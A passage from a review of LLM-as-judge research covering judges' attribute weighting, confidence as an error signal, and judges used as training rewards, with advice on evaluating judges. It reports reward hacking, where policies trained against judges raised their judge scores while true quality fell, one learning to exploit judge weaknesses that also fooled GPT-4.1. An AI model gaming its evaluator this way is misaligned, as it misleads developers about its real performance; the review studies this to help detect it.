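Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, each w is the judge's weight for that attribute, and b is a constant. For example, let d be 1 if A has more and −1 if B does, with b = 0. If plan A is more insightful and plan B is more specific, a judge with a weight of 1.2 on insight and 0.4 on specificity would prefer plan A with a probability of sigmoid(1.2 − 0.4) = 69%. Swapping the weights lowers this to 31%, although the differences between the plans are the same.

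Each judge's fitted weights were stable when the team refitted them on different halves of the data, but the weights differed considerably between judges. These differences in weighting therefore seem to be a real source of disagreement. A small human study found the same pattern on 21 cases chosen because the models disagreed on them. Its seven participants agreed on the attributes 92.8% of the time, but on the better answer only 57.6% of the time.

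But the judges agreed much less on the attributes that matter most. When they preferred different answers, they agreed 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct, compared with 50% by chance. The study also counts an attribute comparison only if each judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders, which leaves out the most doubtful cases. Some of the disagreement is therefore about facts and reflects real errors rather than differences in taste.

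The labels reflect preferences that differ between sources. Longer answers tended to win in Nectar, one of the 17 sources, and to lose in another. A judge that agrees more with one set of labels after training may therefore agree less with the other, without becoming better or worse in general.

Cao and colleagues also adapted judges by keeping each judge's attribute comparisons and fitting only new weights to the labels from each source. This raised average agreement on held-out pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. They also tried SFT with LoRA, but not DPO. With 256 labels per source, reweighting beat SFT on all four judges, by 1.5 to 5.4 points. With the full training set, SFT did better on three of the four.

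These results suggest that a few hundred labels are enough to learn a group's priorities, provided the judge can already detect the relevant differences. The weights are also easy to inspect. The drawback is that judging each pair on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 model calls, though a version with six attributes needs only 12.

### Whether confidence is a useful warning

A judge is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match its accuracy. For example, 80% of the verdicts to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. DPO may make judges overconfident because its loss keeps pushing them towards certainty without limiting that certainty to the kinds of cases they can solve.

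Even an uncalibrated judge's confidence can help flag likely errors if its more confident verdicts are right more often than its less confident ones. Huang and colleagues measured confidence by how concentrated the judge's probabilities were at each token. On the half of a safety test where JudgeLM was most confident, it was right 95.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% on a random half. When they sent the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4, average accuracy over four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% GPT-4 achieved when it judged every case.

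Mukherjee and Sitaram found the opposite on LLMBar. They measured confidence by the gap between the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. This measure scored 0.43 on a scale where 0.5 means that confidence does not predict correctness, so the judges tended to be slightly more confident when they were wrong. Their probe of the judges' internal activations scored about 0.39 higher, but it needed labelled examples.

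The studies used different judges and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. One likely explanation is that low confidence identifies unfamiliar cases but not cases where the judge relies on a shortcut. For example, a judge that has learned to prefer polished answers will be confident when it picks a polished wrong one. Neither result shows whether the judges' probabilities are accurate.

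The probability of a verdict is even harder to interpret when the judge writes a rationale first, because the rationale already favours one side. Sampling several judgements and counting how many reach the same verdict probably gives a better estimate, but it takes more compute.

### Judges as a training signal

A judge's benchmark accuracy doesn't show how its choices affect a model trained on them. Yu and colleagues tested this with RISE-Judge and an internal chat model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and ran a knockout tournament to find the two best and two worst, which they paired for DPO. They trained one version of the chat model on RISE-Judge's choices and another on GPT-4o's.

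On AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark, the model's score rose from 7.20 to 7.40 with GPT-4o's labels and to 7.60 with RISE-Judge's. GPT-4o also graded the test, so any bias should have favoured the model trained on GPT-4o's labels. But the paper reports no repeated runs or error margins, and RISE-Judge's lead was smaller on the two component scores, at 0.02 for language and 0.11 for reasoning. The result suggests that an open judge can replace GPT-4o for labelling, but not that it is clearly better.

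A bad judge can damage a model trained on its verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on LLMBar pairs. When the preference labels came from humans, the trained model favoured the better answer on 82.5% of 80 held-out pairs. When they came from a 7-billion-parameter judge whose verdicts were close to random on this dataset, the model favoured the better answer on 46.3%.

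A judge's small biases can also grow in a model trained on its labels. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) used a judge to choose between pairs of essays by a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on 240 of those pairs with DPO. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of cases. After training, the median essay had 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. Adding a likelihood term to the loss restored much of the length.

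The judge in that experiment had passed a screening test with 16 correct verdicts out of 16. That score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83%, and it doesn't rule out a bias that the test cases don't expose. The experiment covered only one genre and a very small model, but its lesson probably applies more widely, since DPO learns whatever pattern the chosen answers share.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a much larger test of judges as a source of reward. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge, so that its scores defined which answers were good. The experiment had three stages:

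1. The gold-standard judge rated answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. The team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match these ratings. Non-reasoning judges learned by SFT to give only a score. Reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well, and then trained with GRPO.
3. Each small judge supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO, and the gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

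Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually showed reward hacking. Its scores from the training judge kept rising while its scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the gold-standard judge.

Agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set did not predict these outcomes. The table gives agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

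| Judge used for training | Agreement | Result according to the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | high scores |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | high scores |

The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement but led to opposite results. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policy trained with it still failed. A policy in training moves towards answers its judge overrates, and these may be rare or absent in a fixed test set of ordinary answers.

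The high scores were misleading too. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one policy trained with a reasoning judge and found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges instead of writing better answers. The gold-standard judge had the same weaknesses, and so did GPT-4.1, which placed the policy above several leading models of the time on part of a public benchmark. Revising the gold-standard judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. The reasoning judges had therefore learned to match the gold-standard judge's verdicts closely, including the mistaken ones.

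A judge that works well for one round of labelling may fail under longer training, so these results are consistent with RISE-Judge's success as a labeller. Yu and colleagues used their judge to choose among answers that the chat model had already written, whereas Liu and colleagues trained policies against their judges for up to 1,200 steps. The policies' scores under the reasoning judges rose slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps, probably when the policies learned to produce what the judges overrated.

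### What to measure before relying on a judge

How accurate a judge needs to be depends on its use, and its average accuracy can hide a bias that reverses a ranking. Suppose people prefer system A to system B on 60% of prompts, and a judge is right 70% of the time regardless of which system is better. It will favour A on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of prompts, which understates A's lead but ranks the systems correctly. Now suppose the judge is biased towards B's style, so it is right on 60% of the prompts where A is better and 85% of those where B is better. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, but it favours A on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 42% of prompts and ranks B first.

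A user should collect a few hundred cases from the intended application and have at least two people label each one independently. How often the labellers agree shows how clear the labels are. The user can then run the trained judge, its starting model and a strong general model on the same cases, presenting each pair of answers in both orders. For each system being compared and each type of task, it helps to count how many pairs each judge gets right in both orders, gets wrong in both, or decides differently when the order changes. The test should include tasks missing from the training data, particularly safety if the judge will filter unsafe answers.

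If the judge's confidence will determine which cases people review, the user should check how accurate its most confident verdicts are. The check should include cases where the wrong answer is longer or more polished than the right one, because the judge's confidence is most likely to be misplaced there.

A judge that supplies rewards needs further checks while the policy trains. Developers should have people regularly read a sample of outputs, and use tests with checkable answers where possible. A second language model is a weaker check because it may share the judge's flaws. Simple statistics such as answer length can also give an early warning. If the judge's scores keep rising while people's ratings level off or fall, developers should stop training and return to an earlier version of the policy.
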